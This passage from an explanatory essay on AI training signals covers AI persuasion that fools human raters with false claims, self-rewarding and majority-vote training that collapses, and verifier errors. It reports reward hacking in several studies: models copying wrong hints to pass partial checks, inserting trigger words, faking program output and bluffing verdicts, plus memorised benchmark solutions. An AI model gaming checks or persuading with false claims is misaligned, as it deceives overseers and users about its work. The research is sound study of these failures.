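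More recent models are much better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. AI systems raised agreement by about 13.9 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters (9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI) and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

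The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only matched the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

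In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These experiments measured opinions and donations, whereas raters decide whether an answer is correct and may have a source document, a test suite or a bonus for getting it right. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, while a model in training would have to discover that persuasion increases its reward. The finding that applies best to raters is that participants failed to notice false claims, because a rater with three minutes to judge a long answer is in a similar position, unless the answer is a program they can run. Expertise may give only modest protection, since AI's advantage over people was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the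 issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again. A rating collected weeks after an answer might therefore be less influenced by persuasion than one collected immediately. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether people's later opinions were better informed.

### Where people judge well

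Defenders of human ratings can reply that most of these failures come from poor conditions for judging. People can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. With the passages restored, Chandna and colleagues' model learned to answer correctly from a reward model trained on ordinary people's preferences. This suggests that human opinion can be a good training signal when the judge sees the evidence, though it is only indirect evidence about human raters because a model applied the preferences.

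The reply is weaker when a single check does not cover everything that could be wrong with the work. The manager can easily confirm that the function merged Maria and Marco Rossi, but not that it will never merge another couple. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. They could run any program they liked, but a few simple tests could not cover everything in the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

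People also judge an answer better when they have seen what it led to, and Silver and Sutton largely agree with the defenders of human judgement on this. But a customer may never notice that her record has disappeared, and a user encouraged by a chatbot to leave a job may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

Even raters who are easily fooled when they apply a standard may still be the right people to choose it.

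### How to tell when ratings have stopped helping

Wen and colleagues' comparison of raters before and after training provides the basis for a better test. Researchers would need a domain in which slow and expensive methods can establish the right answers, such as full test suites or experts with unlimited time. The test would have four steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on human ratings and another on the true answers, and give both copies, and the raters, all the information that the task requires.
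2. At regular intervals, ask new raters to judge answers from both copies and from the original model, without telling them which is which.
3. Compare the raters' approval with the true accuracy of each copy, and measure how often raters accept wrong answers.
4. Repeat the training with more raters, more time per answer and fresh ratings of the model's latest work.

Suppose the original model is right 60% of the time and the copy trained on true answers reaches 80%. If the copy trained on ratings reaches 75%, it has made three-quarters of the possible gain. If it stays at 60% while approval rises by ten points, training on ratings has only made it more convincing. The improvement in the copy trained on true answers shows that the task was learnable, which answers Chandna and colleagues' main objection to the original study. The fourth step shows whether the problem is hurried raters and an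 outdated reward model, which developers can fix, or the limits of what people can recognise. If accuracy still doesn't improve, unaided human ratings are no longer useful for training in that domain, at least for models of that ability. Researchers could then test whether assistance such as debate makes them useful again.

The first step needs a list of true answers, and nobody has one for apologies. The closest substitute may be to ask recipients again some months later, when they remember the letter's wording less clearly and know whether the company repeated its mistake.

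## Does a self-generated reward stay tied to the truth?

A model can score its own work even where nobody has a list of true answers, and producing these labels takes only computing time. But a reward computed from the model's own outputs adds no new facts, so it can raise accuracy only by drawing out knowledge already in the model. This works if the answers the model scores highly tend to be right, and if that stays true as training changes the model.

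### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman systems would need superhuman feedback. They objected that human raters are limited and that the usual reward model stays frozen while the language model improves. They therefore had one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, write several answers to each request, grade them, and train on the resulting preference pairs.

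After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and it had also become better at grading. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers, so those wins depend on another model's preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, criticises the method for neglecting the judge. Once the judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the model starts to exploit it. A follow-up method, meta-rewarding, adds a third role, in which the model grades its own judgments and trains on those grades too. It also corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. But the same model fills all three roles, so a mistake it makes consistently can pass every check.

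### Votes and confidence scores

Much of the later work on mathematics replaces the written verdict with a formula. In majority voting, the model makes N attempts at a problem, and attempt i earns

r_i = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

If nine of sixteen attempts end in 42 and the rest are scattered, those nine earn 1, whether or not 42 is right.

Confidence scores need only one attempt. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a confident model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread:

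r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's distribution for token t, U gives every token the same probability, and KL is the KL divergence between the two. Another reward favours low entropy, where entropy measures uncertainty about the next token:

r = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t), with H(p) = −Σ p log p

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. An even probability split gives a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. With a 90–10 split, the divergence rises to 0.51 and the entropy falls to 0.33. Both rewards rise whichever token is favored, because neither formula includes the right answer.

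Other versions reward the probability of the whole answer or its average log-probability per token. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a similar version, where the reward is the answer's log-probability. An answer twice as likely as another then scores log 2, or about 0.69, higher. This reward is easier to analyse than a judge that reads and grades answers, but it is a narrower kind of judgement.

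### Sharpening

Suppose 45% of the functions that a model writes for the duplicate-removal task merge all records with the same email address, 40% keep couples separate, and 15% do something else. The company wants couples kept separate, so the most common answer is wrong, but with enough attempts it will still win the vote and earn the reward.

A standard training objective is the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the current model, where b sets how strongly the penalty holds the model in place. For a fixed reward, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/b) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With b = 0.5, the winning answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.39, and its new probability is

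(0.45 × 7.39) / (0.45 × 7.39 + 0.40 + 0.15) ≈ 0.86

The other answers keep their weights but lose probability in the rescaling.

| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front at the start | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Second at the start | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| All others | 15% | 4% | 1% |

One update has lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 10%. If the right answer had started at 45% and the wrong one at 40%, accuracy would have risen to 86%. A five-point difference at the start therefore determines whether the update raises or lowers accuracy.

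He and colleagues derive this rule and call the process sharpening. They point out that the 86% is the optimum for a fixed reward and a real training step moves only part of the way towards it. They also prove that repeated updates raise the probability of the initial majority answer to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote. That condition requires many attempts. With only sixteen, the right answer in the first case would still win a little over a third of the votes by luck.

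Sharpening can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some problems. Suppose the right answer leads on 60 problems out of 100 and the wrong one leads on the other 40, with the same percentages as before. Accuracy starts at 43%, reaches about 56% after one full update and approaches 60% as the updates continue. That limit is the share of problems on which the untrained model's majority vote was right. A developer could reach the same accuracy by taking votes from the untrained model, although the trained model needs only one attempt per problem.

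### How accuracy rises and then falls

To test intrinsic rewards, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy on majority votes and another on true answers. At first, the copy trained on votes matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

In one study, researchers tuned four training settings, including the number of attempts and the strength of the KL penalty, for five intrinsic rewards. The model's performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

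The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The two rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetition, because a phrase the model has already written several times is easy to predict and so raises the reward.

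Sharpening each problem separately doesn't fully explain the fall, because accuracy in the example with 100 problems would then have levelled off at 60%. But all the problems share one set of parameters, so training on one changes the answers to others. A model that answered "0" to every problem would always match the majority vote but almost never be right.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, using 1,024 examples to test self-generated rewards. Under majority voting, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining gained from voting. Training with self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting they tried.

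The same models often improved even when some of the labels were wrong. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half were wrong. One likely reason voting was more dangerous is that the model can change the result of a vote, and earn the full reward by making all its attempts agree, whereas the wrong labels in this experiment stayed fixed.

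Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones, so a rise in accuracy at the start of training may be weak evidence that the reward is good. Some of the rise may come from learning the required answer format.

### What delays the collapse

According to He and colleagues, when a model collapses depends mainly on how well its initial confidence matches correctness. A Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout, while the corresponding base model's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. A Llama base model failed by step 40. Batch size and the number of attempts also changed the timing, but the ranking of models stayed roughly the same.

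Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama base model, which had failed to learn from majority votes, to imitate full worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with majority votes then produced modest gains. The gains were much larger when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help.

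They attribute the difference to what they call reasoning faithfulness, meaning that a model's written steps support its final answer. Llama models often reached right answers through steps that did not justify them, which suggests memorisation. However, the researchers had kept only worked examples with correct final answers, so although the model judged itself during reinforcement learning, outside knowledge of the correct answers had already shaped it.

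The number of training problems also matters. When He and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but exploited the vote with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. After training on 32 problems, the Qwen model's answers had moved about half as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as after training on 512. Developers can therefore train a model on a small batch of questions just before it answers them. On one competition set of 40 problems, this improved accuracy without a collapse.

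In a more surprising test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more consistent in those wrong answers, yet it scored better on two other sets of problems. This is good evidence that a small amount of self-scoring need not be harmful, but it also shows that better scores on other problems do not prove that the rewards were right.

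A different kind of self-scoring lasted longer in their experiments. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. As with the factors of 8,051, an answer is easier to check than to find. The model wrote an expression, then answered a separate question about whether it was correct, and this judgment became the reward. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

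Self-checking still depends on the model's ability. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, but the base version learned with only one of two wordings of the checking question. Self-checking helps on this puzzle because the model can do the arithmetic more reliably than the search. It would offer no such advantage in checking whether a function handles couples correctly if the same model had misinterpreted the company's rule.

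### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

A model can also use its verdicts to revise its work. Suppose it solves 60 problems out of 100 and then reviews all its answers. If it repairs 20% of the wrong ones, it gains 8 problems. If it also spoils 20% of the right ones, it loses 12, and its score falls to 56. In general, revision helps when

(1 − a) × f > a × s

where a is the initial accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. At 90% accuracy, fixing half the wrong answers adds 5 points, and spoiling 6% of the right ones removes slightly more.

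In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can improve by checking and revising their own work. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", then A is a knight and B is a knave. Each puzzle has one solution, so the researchers could compare the models' own labels with the correct ones.

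The model generated several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. It kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed and trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. In the revision method, it used its own feedback to rewrite rejected solutions, then learned from the pairs in which it accepted the rewrite. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight.

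| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model in the table did almost as well as it did when trained on true answers. Smaller models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when they revised. The column for the models' own verdicts makes the method look better than it is, because it shows only the best result from four thresholds for accepting a verdict. The smallest model got worse at the other three thresholds. A developer without true answers would not know which threshold to choose.

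More rounds of self-training did not close the gap for the four-billion-parameter model. Three rounds took it to 44.1%, and moving from easier puzzles to harder ones took it to 44.8%, but using true answers in the second stage took it to 53.3%. Self-training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed. Sharpening would produce this pattern, since the model more often finds answers it could already find, without finding many new ones.

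The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. After the four-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts about open-ended reasoning problems, its scores rose by 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another, and fell by 0.2 on a third. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, but they could not separate the effect of this from the effect of the change in subject matter.

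### The argument from coherence

There is a serious theoretical case for self-improvement. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, start from reports that some methods without labels have matched training on correct answers. They explain this by coherence, which measures how well a whole set of answers fits together:

χ = Σ log₂ P(a_n | a_1, …, a_(n−1))

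Here a_n is the answer to question n, and P is the probability that a pretrained model gives it after seeing the earlier answers.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers, 35% use mustard and 35% use something else. On chips, 30% use mayonnaise, 35% ketchup and 35% something else. Mayonnaise is therefore the least likely answer for either food. But everyone who uses it on one food also uses it on the other, while the other choices are unrelated. Mayonnaise on both then has a probability of 0.30, compared with about 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Their coherence scores are −1.74 and −2.51, so the mayonnaise pair ranks higher.

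Coherence can therefore correct a model's first choice, which sharpening answers one question at a time cannot do. The negative of the coherence score is also roughly the number of bits needed to describe the set of answers, so a coherent set follows a compact pattern. Qiu and colleagues prove that a preference for such patterns raises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and that the bound is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the true answers. They caution that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than others on ordinary problems.

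The test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and school mathematics questions. The model answered 100 questions, then repeatedly answered most of them again with some of its current answers in its context. Its parameters never changed. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these questions and from about 30% to 40% on separate ones.

The average of each run's best round was higher, at 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the true answers. Early trials sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. To prevent this, the researchers drew each new answer from an even mixture of two sources, one using the current answers and the other using only the original prompt.

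Coherence also helped detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, then wrote deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A very small Qwen model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on coherence, measured as how much more probable the solutions became as a group than separately. A false method may look convincing on one problem but fit badly with the solutions to related problems.

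But a false rule can also produce coherent results. "One email address means one customer" is a short, consistent rule, and applying it to every record produces a highly coherent database. The rule the company wants has exceptions that depend on who is married to whom. A model without that information cannot recover the exceptions by making its answers more consistent. This fits Qiu and colleagues' theorem, whose guarantee weakens as the model's expectations move away from the true answers.

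### Gains from self-made training data

Sick and colleagues' method, in which a model trains on questions it wrote itself, provides further evidence in favour. When their small model answered without written reasoning, its average gain was 88% of that from a similar method using human-written questions and answers. Its MMLU score rose from 37.5% to 47.7%, the 10.2-point gain mentioned earlier. But before training, the model already scored 69.9% when it could write out its reasoning, and training added only 1.2 points to that score. Much of the larger gain may therefore reflect knowledge that the model already had but could not use when answering directly.

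How the model used its generated answers made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded it for agreeing with those answers, its MMLU score without written reasoning fell by 0.2 points. The successful version showed the answers only to the teacher, the slowly updated copy that the model learns to match. The teacher could draw on its other knowledge and did not have to repeat the answer.

This also made training more tolerant of mistakes. The researchers switched off their quality filters and replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. The model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score, while a copy that imitated the answers directly finished 4.4 points below. Even so, Sick and colleagues say that their method can only amplify existing knowledge, and that their filters don't catch errors that the model makes consistently. A version trained on three subject areas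 at once lost 4.9 points on a separate mathematics test.

Another option is to use several models, since different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models answer each question in turn. The last model saw the earlier answers, and its answer became the reference that determined how strongly the others learned from the exchange. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests, although the gains tended to level off with repeated training.

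### Model collapse and real data

Repeated training on generated data can damage a model even without any reward. Researchers call this model collapse, a name He and colleagues also use for the fall in accuracy under intrinsic rewards. In the usual experiment, a model trains on real data and generates a new dataset, the next model trains on that dataset and generates another, and so on. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the damage mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

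A random sample can easily miss rare cases. If 1% of customers share an email address with a spouse, a random sample of 100 customers has a 37% chance of including none of them. A model trained only on a sample without these customers has no evidence that they exist, and neither does a model trained only on its output.

A simple average shows why keeping the real data helps. Suppose each generation estimates customers' average age from a sample, then generates a new sample of the same size around its estimate. If each new sample replaces the last, every generation adds an equal amount of random error. After G generations, the expected squared error is G times that of the first estimate. If each generation instead keeps the real sample and all the generated ones, the newest sample makes up only 1/G of the data and adds 1/G² as much error. The total is then

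1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in experiments with several kinds and sizes of model. Replacing real data with generated data led towards collapse, while adding generated data to the real data avoided it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that even when real data is kept, its share of the total is 1/G at generation G, so it still falls towards zero.

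Training on generated data can avoid collapse without improving the model. In the example, the error stays bounded but is always larger than with the real sample alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) criticizes accumulation because it can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses that each round needs fresh real data, in a high enough proportion. For the company, this means continuing to add real customer records, including couples' records, whenever it trains on generated ones.

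Self-rewarding adds selection to this process. The errors in the average-age example are random, while a majority vote pushes every round towards answers that were already common. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, so selecting by popularity could lose rare cases faster than random sampling would. Selection could instead slow that loss if it reliably kept rare correct answers, but the model would need some way to recognise them.

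### When self-scoring helps

Before using majority votes, developers can check a small labelled sample to see how often the vote is right. In the sharpening example, where the leading answer has 45% and the next has 40%, training raises average accuracy only if the right answer leads on more than about 42% of the problems. The threshold depends on those percentages. The sample must resemble the training problems, because a model whose votes are reliable on arithmetic may still be wrong about nearly every couple in the database.

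A short trial run can also help. He and colleagues propose training a model on its own votes until fewer than 1% of its rewards are accurate, and counting the steps. The count ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The trial used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They describe the trial as needing no true answers, but they measure reward accuracy by comparing the model's rewards with true ones, so some labels seem necessary.

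Scarce true answers may be most useful late in training. In Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the four-billion-parameter model reached 53.3% when it trained on its own verdicts first and true answers second, the same score as when both stages used true answers. When true answers came first, the later stage of training on its own verdicts moved the score from 46.6% to between 45.4% and 48.0%, depending on the threshold. The result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. If it holds more widely, a company with few checked records could train a model on its own verdicts first and save those records for the final stage.

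## Do external checks settle the matter?

The company's checked records are useful because the model cannot change them by agreeing with itself. Test suites, proof checkers and measured outcomes are independent of the model in the same way, and they can score far more work. These verifiers do most of the scoring on some tasks, but they don't remove the need for people or the system to judge the work. Somebody wrote the standard that each verifier applies, and a model in training can learn to pass the check without doing what the check was meant to test.

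### Why checking can be easier than solving

The AI researcher Jason Wei explains the appeal of verifiers in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The solution to a sudoku, like the factors of 8,051, is much easier to check than to find. Other tasks lack this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

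A task can be easier to check when somebody has done much of the checking in advance. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and code that is tedious to check by reading is quick to check with a thorough set of tests.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five helpful properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. The duplicate-removal task has fast tests that can run in parallel. But people at the company do not agree on what a good solution is until someone decides how to handle couples, and how closely the results track quality depends on which cases the tests include.

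Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI were easy to check and that AI has since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few that could show whether progress on them was slower. His explanation is still plausible, since fast and accurate checks allow many training steps with a clear signal in each.

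### The standard behind the check

Suppose none of the company's ten tests includes two different customers with the same name. A function that handles shared email addresses correctly, but also merges any two records with the same full name, will pass all ten. In use, it will delete the record of one of two unrelated customers called David Jones. The computer ran the tests correctly, but they didn't catch this error because the person who chose them missed a case.

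A proof can cover every possible list of customers, but someone still has to state what to prove. If the company asks for a proof that the output never contains two records with the same name, the function that deletes David Jones meets the specification, and so does one that always returns an empty list. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, explains that Lean, a widely used proof checker, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit described in the survey reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

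Silver and Sutton favour a grounded reward, meaning a measured outcome, but people set the standard when they choose what to measure. If the company counts complaints, the deletion lowers the score only if David Jones phones to complain. If he takes his business elsewhere without complaining, the function appears to have worked.

People may notice a gap in the standard only after a model has exploited it. A model rewarded for right answers to medical questions may skip the reasoning it was instructed to give. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) added one penalty for skipping the reasoning and another for putting it in the wrong place. The verifier could already check whether an answer was right, but people had to decide that the model should also follow the instructions about reasoning.

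### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can err by passing wrong work (a false acceptance) or failing correct work (a false rejection). For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi find that which mistake is more common depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

| Verifier | More common mistake | Example from the survey |
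|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with a key | False rejection | On one mathematics test, a checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances |
| Test suite for programs | False acceptance | An automated search found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| Language model as judge | False acceptance | On the same mathematics test, a judge had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% |

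External checks are not always reliable. When a language model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of its attempts were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers, with 70% of the difference in reward that a perfect verifier would give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J, the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate. Random mistakes mostly slow learning if J is positive, but if it is zero or negative, more training won't help and may make the model worse.

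In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, so J does not fully predict the result.

### When a model can learn the mistake

False acceptances do much more harm if the model can produce them at will. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the model starts by using the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. Suppose each round of training multiplies each approach's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of using the shortcut then grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round.

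| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

With more rounds, measured success would approach 100% and true success would approach zero. In this example, honest attempts never improve. In real training they often do, so the result depends on whether they improve before the system comes to rely on the shortcut.

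Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, got almost the same result in an experiment with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model against a verifier. A small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each request included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

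Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how improving attempts can compete with a shortcut. They start from the fact that tests can show that a program is wrong but cannot show that it is right. In their coding experiment, a model judged whether a short program had a bug. It earned b for calling the program correct, which the reward deliberately did not check, and r for calling it buggy and giving an input on which it failed. If the model's bug reports are valid with probability p, then on a buggy program an honest report pays more on average when

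p × r > b

One model started with a 0.735 chance (p) of succeeding when it made an honest attempt. If the rewards for success (r) and for bluffing (b) were both 1, it would get 1 for bluffing and an average of 0.735 for an honest attempt. Across seven sets of conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run ended in near-total bluffing when p × r was above b at the start.

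Honest attempts could sometimes prevail even when p × r started slightly below that threshold. When it started at 95% of b on a logic task, all four runs moved towards bluffing and then recovered, because training made the model's honest attempts succeed more often. Four comparison runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed. Raising the reward for bug reports too far caused the opposite mistake. When p × r was three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

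### Delay, plateau or collapse

A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much damage the verifier will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of mistake at a time to the verifier.

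When the verifier rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first, but this only delayed training. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector by adding repetitive English words. False acceptances did more lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but improving at it earned little extra reward.

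When the trigger was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. The model had learned to write what looked like program code and then make up its output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how common the rewarded habit is at the start and whether it goes with right or wrong answers.

In another test, they accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When they accepted only those on one side of the right answer, there were fewer false acceptances at the start but the result was worse, apparently because this pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

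Some false acceptances do little harm in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied programming tests that were incomplete from the start. It reports that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. The false acceptances also did not grow over 800 training steps. A gap in the tests may therefore stay harmless in training if the model finds no general way to exploit it, although the function that deletes David Jones would still be faulty. Almost all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so it is uncertain how often models will find such shortcuts in other work.

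### Checking the verifier's verdicts

Moya and colleagues repeated their experiment with audits that showed whether an accepted answer was correct. The training procedure used the results to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. The model reached 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

The audits supplied information that the training records lacked. If the verifier rewards wrong answers the same as right ones, the records look the same whether or not the accepted answers contain errors. For example, the company's test results would be identical if it really wanted to merge everyone called David Jones. The experiment was a favourable case for audits because they were always accurate and the verifier never rejected a correct answer.

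Egashira and colleagues also switched to an accurate verifier at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps largely repaired training that would have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Verifier mistakes also distort the measurements developers use to decide whether a model has improved. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem to remove faulty tests.

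OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set may be much lower, but it is at least 16%, counting only the faulty problems found in the audit.

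Remembering the solutions inflated models' scores. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A model that remembers a function name the problem description doesn't mention can pass a test that a better programmer would fail for not knowing the name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

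The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through weak tests, memory or a lucky guess about an unstated requirement.

### Three time horizons for one model

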